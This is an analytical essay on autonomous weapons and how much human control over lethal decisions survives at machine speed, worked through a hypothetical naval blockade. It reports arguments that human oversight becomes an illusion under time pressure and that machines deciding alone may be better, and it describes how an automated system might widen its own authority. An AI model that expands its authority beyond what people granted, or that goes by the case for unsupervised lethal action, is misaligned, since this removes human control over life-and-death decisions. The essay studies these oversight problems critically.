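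Autonomous weapons also suit some places better than others. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, argues that they may work at high altitude, in structured airspace or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire after snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts all seemed to agree on where the enemy was. The fire wounded two Rangers. This supports caution about ground combat, but a person made the mistake with every advantage available, and Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped. At sea, the waters of a blockade may be much more crowded than the open ocean, because merchant ships want to go there.

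People can set the limits badly, as they did with the Patriot criteria that a descending Tornado matched. The enemy can also learn the limits. If a ship's system may shoot down six drones, the enemy can send six cheap ones and then the real attack. If the boundary is 10 kilometres, the enemy can wait at 11. Circumstances can also change, and a captain who gave the order at dawn may not have known that a hospital ship would arrive at ten. If the enemy is jamming communications, a drone already in flight won't receive the correction. Annett and Giordano make a related point in their April article, that human influence is weakest "at the moment it matters most" when constraints are set in advance.

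### The chocolate factory

*Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, by Hill and Gerras of the US Army War College, takes its title from an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy*. Two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat some and stuff others into their clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got past them and calls for it to run faster.

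In their essay, Hill and Gerras dispute the common view that people working with AI will outperform either people or AI alone. They argue in three steps that even if human judgment is excellent, a fast war will put people in conditions where they can't use it.

More sensors, more autonomous weapons and more connections between them will produce a growing number of complicated decisions, with less time for each.

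People become a bottleneck because they can't work as fast as the machines and, in this account, can't slow the pace of the fighting. Late decisions also make the following ones out of date. If a system makes 30 recommendations an hour and the staff can check 20, the queue grows by ten every hour. After 80 minutes, a new recommendation has to wait 40 minutes before anyone checks it, and a mobile launcher may have left by then.

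In the third step, people improvise. They could ask for help, but everyone else is just as busy, and giving up goes against military culture. So they may bundle decisions, approving 15 strikes as a single package without knowing much about any of them. They may accept whatever the machine recommends. Or they may change its settings without permission by lowering the priority of some decisions, extending deadlines, asking for summaries instead of details, or letting the machine do more on its own.

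Hill and Gerras conclude that human control then becomes an illusion, because the machine is making decisions that its designers meant a person to make. Senior commanders don't know this, since the records still show human approval. Hill and Gerras also conclude that the system may work worse than one designed to run without human control. Its parts depend on each other, so one hidden shortcut can cause failures elsewhere. They think weapons that make lethal decisions alone are probably inevitable, and suggest that a machine built to weigh the risk to people could be more compassionate than a hurried person using a machine that wasn't built to do so.

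The third step is plausible. Patriot crews trusted their screens in 2003, and an Israeli officer described being only "a stamp of approval". The second step is weaker. Hill and Gerras use Israel's Lavender system as evidence that the targets never stop coming, but the army could have left many of those names until the next day. In the comedy, too, the belt speeds up because the supervisor orders it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* also says that a cycle with a person at the "decide" step can run only at human speed, but that this isn't always a problem, since people should make most of the decisions we care about.

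Their case for letting a machine decide alone also requires evidence, which they don't provide, that the machine would make fewer harmful mistakes than a force that slows down, adds reviewers or attacks fewer targets. Removing a useless human check saves time, but it doesn't make the machine's choice correct. The machine may well make fewer such mistakes against incoming missiles, but it is hard to see why it would when the targets are buildings.

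### Six hours of a blockade

Suppose that a fleet of ten warships begins to blockade an enemy port at 6 a.m. Nobody has fired yet. By noon the fleet has had to make four decisions:

- A missile is 20 seconds from hitting a destroyer.
- A drone is following another ship, and in three minutes will have a position accurate enough to aim a missile.
- A launcher on the enemy's mainland will be ready to fire in 40 minutes.
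- The staff propose an attack on the enemy's command centres, which will still be there in the evening.

The table applies each proposal's general rules to these decisions. The last proposal is the least specific, so its column assumes that machines take over wherever human approval would cause a harmful delay.

| Decision | Role shifts with danger | Five-second minimum | Limits set in advance | Machines decide at machine speed | What could go wrong |
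|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile, 20 seconds | Machine fires, officer can stop it | Machine fires under the exemption | Machine fires at missiles close to the ship | Machine | The "missile" is a friendly aircraft or a false track |
| Drone, 3 minutes | Captain | Operator, after at least five seconds | Machine, if the drone is inside the area and under the cap | Captain for one drone, machine for dozens | The drone belongs to a neutral country, or shooting it down starts the war |
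| Mainland launcher, 40 minutes | Senior command or political leaders | Whoever has the authority, after at least five seconds | Senior command, because the mainland is outside the area | Senior command for one launcher, perhaps a machine for many | The launcher fires first, or the strike brings nuclear forces into the crisis |
| Command centres, hours | Political leaders | Whoever has the authority, after at least five seconds | Political leaders | Political leaders, using options the software has ranked | The enemy fears a wider attack, or nobody is left who can order a ceasefire |

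All four proposals let the machine deal with the missile because even a short delay can rule out a second shot. Suppose the system needs 2 seconds to identify the missile, its interceptor takes 6 seconds to reach it, and seeing whether the shot worked takes another 2. The first interceptor arrives after 8 seconds and a second, if needed, after 16. With a five-second delay at the start, the second would arrive after 21 seconds, when the missile has already hit. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, the delay raises the chance of losing the destroyer from 9% to 30%. People still control this decision, but they do so before 6 a.m., when they set the range and speed that count as an attack and test them against the airliners that use the route.

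With three minutes, the captain can ask whether any ally is flying a drone nearby and try to jam the drone's link before shooting, since jamming is easier to reverse than a missile strike. Political leaders should tell the captain beforehand whether the fleet may fire first, because that shot could turn a blockade into a war.

The launcher is the hardest of the four. If analysts need 10 minutes to check the images and the fleet's missile needs 10 minutes to arrive, 20 minutes remain to find and brief someone with the authority to attack the mainland. That is enough if a minister is waiting by a secure telephone, but not if the minister is on an aeroplane, in which case a travel schedule has effectively determined who decides. A government planning a blockade can avoid this by keeping someone with that authority available, or by predelegating a narrower power, such as permission to strike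 the launcher only after it has fired.

Delegating the attack on the command centres gains nothing. The time pressure would be induced, and the people inside them may be the ones who could stop the enemy's other forces.

The five-second minimum doesn't change the outcome of any of the four decisions, because it exempts the first and the others allow far more time. It would matter mainly in attacks on people or vehicles where an autonomous weapon could otherwise fire at once but doesn't need to. Hill and Gerras's argument doesn't apply to a single drone. But if 40 drones approach within ten minutes, the captain has 15 seconds for each instead of three minutes. It would then be reasonable to let the machine shoot at drones that come close, within limits agreed beforehand. The decision level has changed because somebody has concluded that a new phase has begun, even though the drones are the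 same as before.

### Who declares a new phase

An essay by Annett and Giordano in Breaking Defense comes closest to an answer. It includes "transition conditions", the conditions under which a system changes how it behaves, among the responsibilities of command, so commanders should write them. The essay doesn't say who decides during the fighting that the conditions have been met.

A machine could declare an attack fastest, but it would then be increasing its own authority based on its own sensors, and a false track could cause both the alarm and the permission to fire. Suppose that each ship's software wrongly declares an attack once in 1,000 hours. Ten ships would run the software for a combined 60 hours in the first six hours of a war, which gives a 6% chance of at least one false declaration. Over a month there would be about seven. If a captain has to confirm each declaration and rejects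 nine in ten false ones, the chance for the first six hours falls to about 0.6%.

A ship's captain knows what is happening around the ship and would also be the first to die in an attack. This is a good reason to let the captain switch on the ship's own defences, but also a reason to hesitate before letting the captain strike the mainland. A fleet commander can see whether the other ships are under attack, and political leaders may know that the enemy has just apologised.

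It would be sensible to make the machine's authority easier to reduce than to increase. Anyone in the chain of command could reduce it at once, but only a named person at a higher level could increase it, except in close defence. A mistaken reduction could still lead to the loss of a ship, but accepting that risk would make it hard for one frightened person or one faulty radar to widen a war.

Human control may also erode without anyone declaring anything. Project Ploughshares warns that this can happen through small changes in how decisions are framed, accelerated and carried out. During the 40-drone attack, an officer might raise the automation setting, and the next watch might leave it there for convenience. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design that automatically sends ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level and records human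 interventions. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. The design would help only if an operator under pressure couldn't change the threshold for what counts as ambiguous, and changing it is one of the shortcuts Hill and Gerras expect.

### Authority that runs out

Delegated authority tends to stay in place because someone has to act to take it back. With an expiry time, it ends unless someone renews it. The fleet commander might allow automatic fire at drones for two hours, after which each ship returns to human approval unless the commander extends the permission. Such a rule would suit the waivers ARI proposes, since ARI doesn't say how long a waiver would last.

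Expiry makes leaders reconsider an order, but it can't make them more cautious. Israel issued its order on 7 October 2023, and the army began to tighten its rules only in November. If the order had run out after 48 hours, senior officers would have had to decide again on 9 October, when Israel was no longer in the first hours of the attack. They might well have renewed it, especially if the prime minister was demanding more strikes, as +972 reported.

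A time limit on permission to fire can be dangerous because it may run out in the middle of an attack. If permission ends at noon, an enemy that knows the schedule could jam the fleet's radios at 11:55 to prevent its renewal. Permission to defend against incoming missiles should therefore not expire while the ships are in danger. Permission to shoot at drones could last a few hours, with a short extension if a ship is under attack and out of contact. Permission to strike a launcher on the mainland could cover only that launcher and end with the strike.

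Renewals also take time. If ten ships each need one every two hours, the commander has 120 a day to consider, or one every 12 minutes. Hill and Gerras would expect the commander to start approving them all together without reading them. Renewing every 12 hours would cut the number to 20 a day, leaving time to ask how often each system fired, what it hit and whether the reason for the delegation still exists.

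Pauses work better for attacks than for defence. A fleet can stop striking the mainland for an hour while it keeps shooting down incoming missiles. Analysts could use that time to check whether the first strikes hit their intended targets, and ministers could telephone the other side. The enemy might use it to move its launchers. Delay matters little for strikes on fixed targets, so a plan could require a pause after a set number of them that only political leaders could cancel. Unlike the treaty for a simultaneous halt, this doesn't depend on the enemy pausing too.
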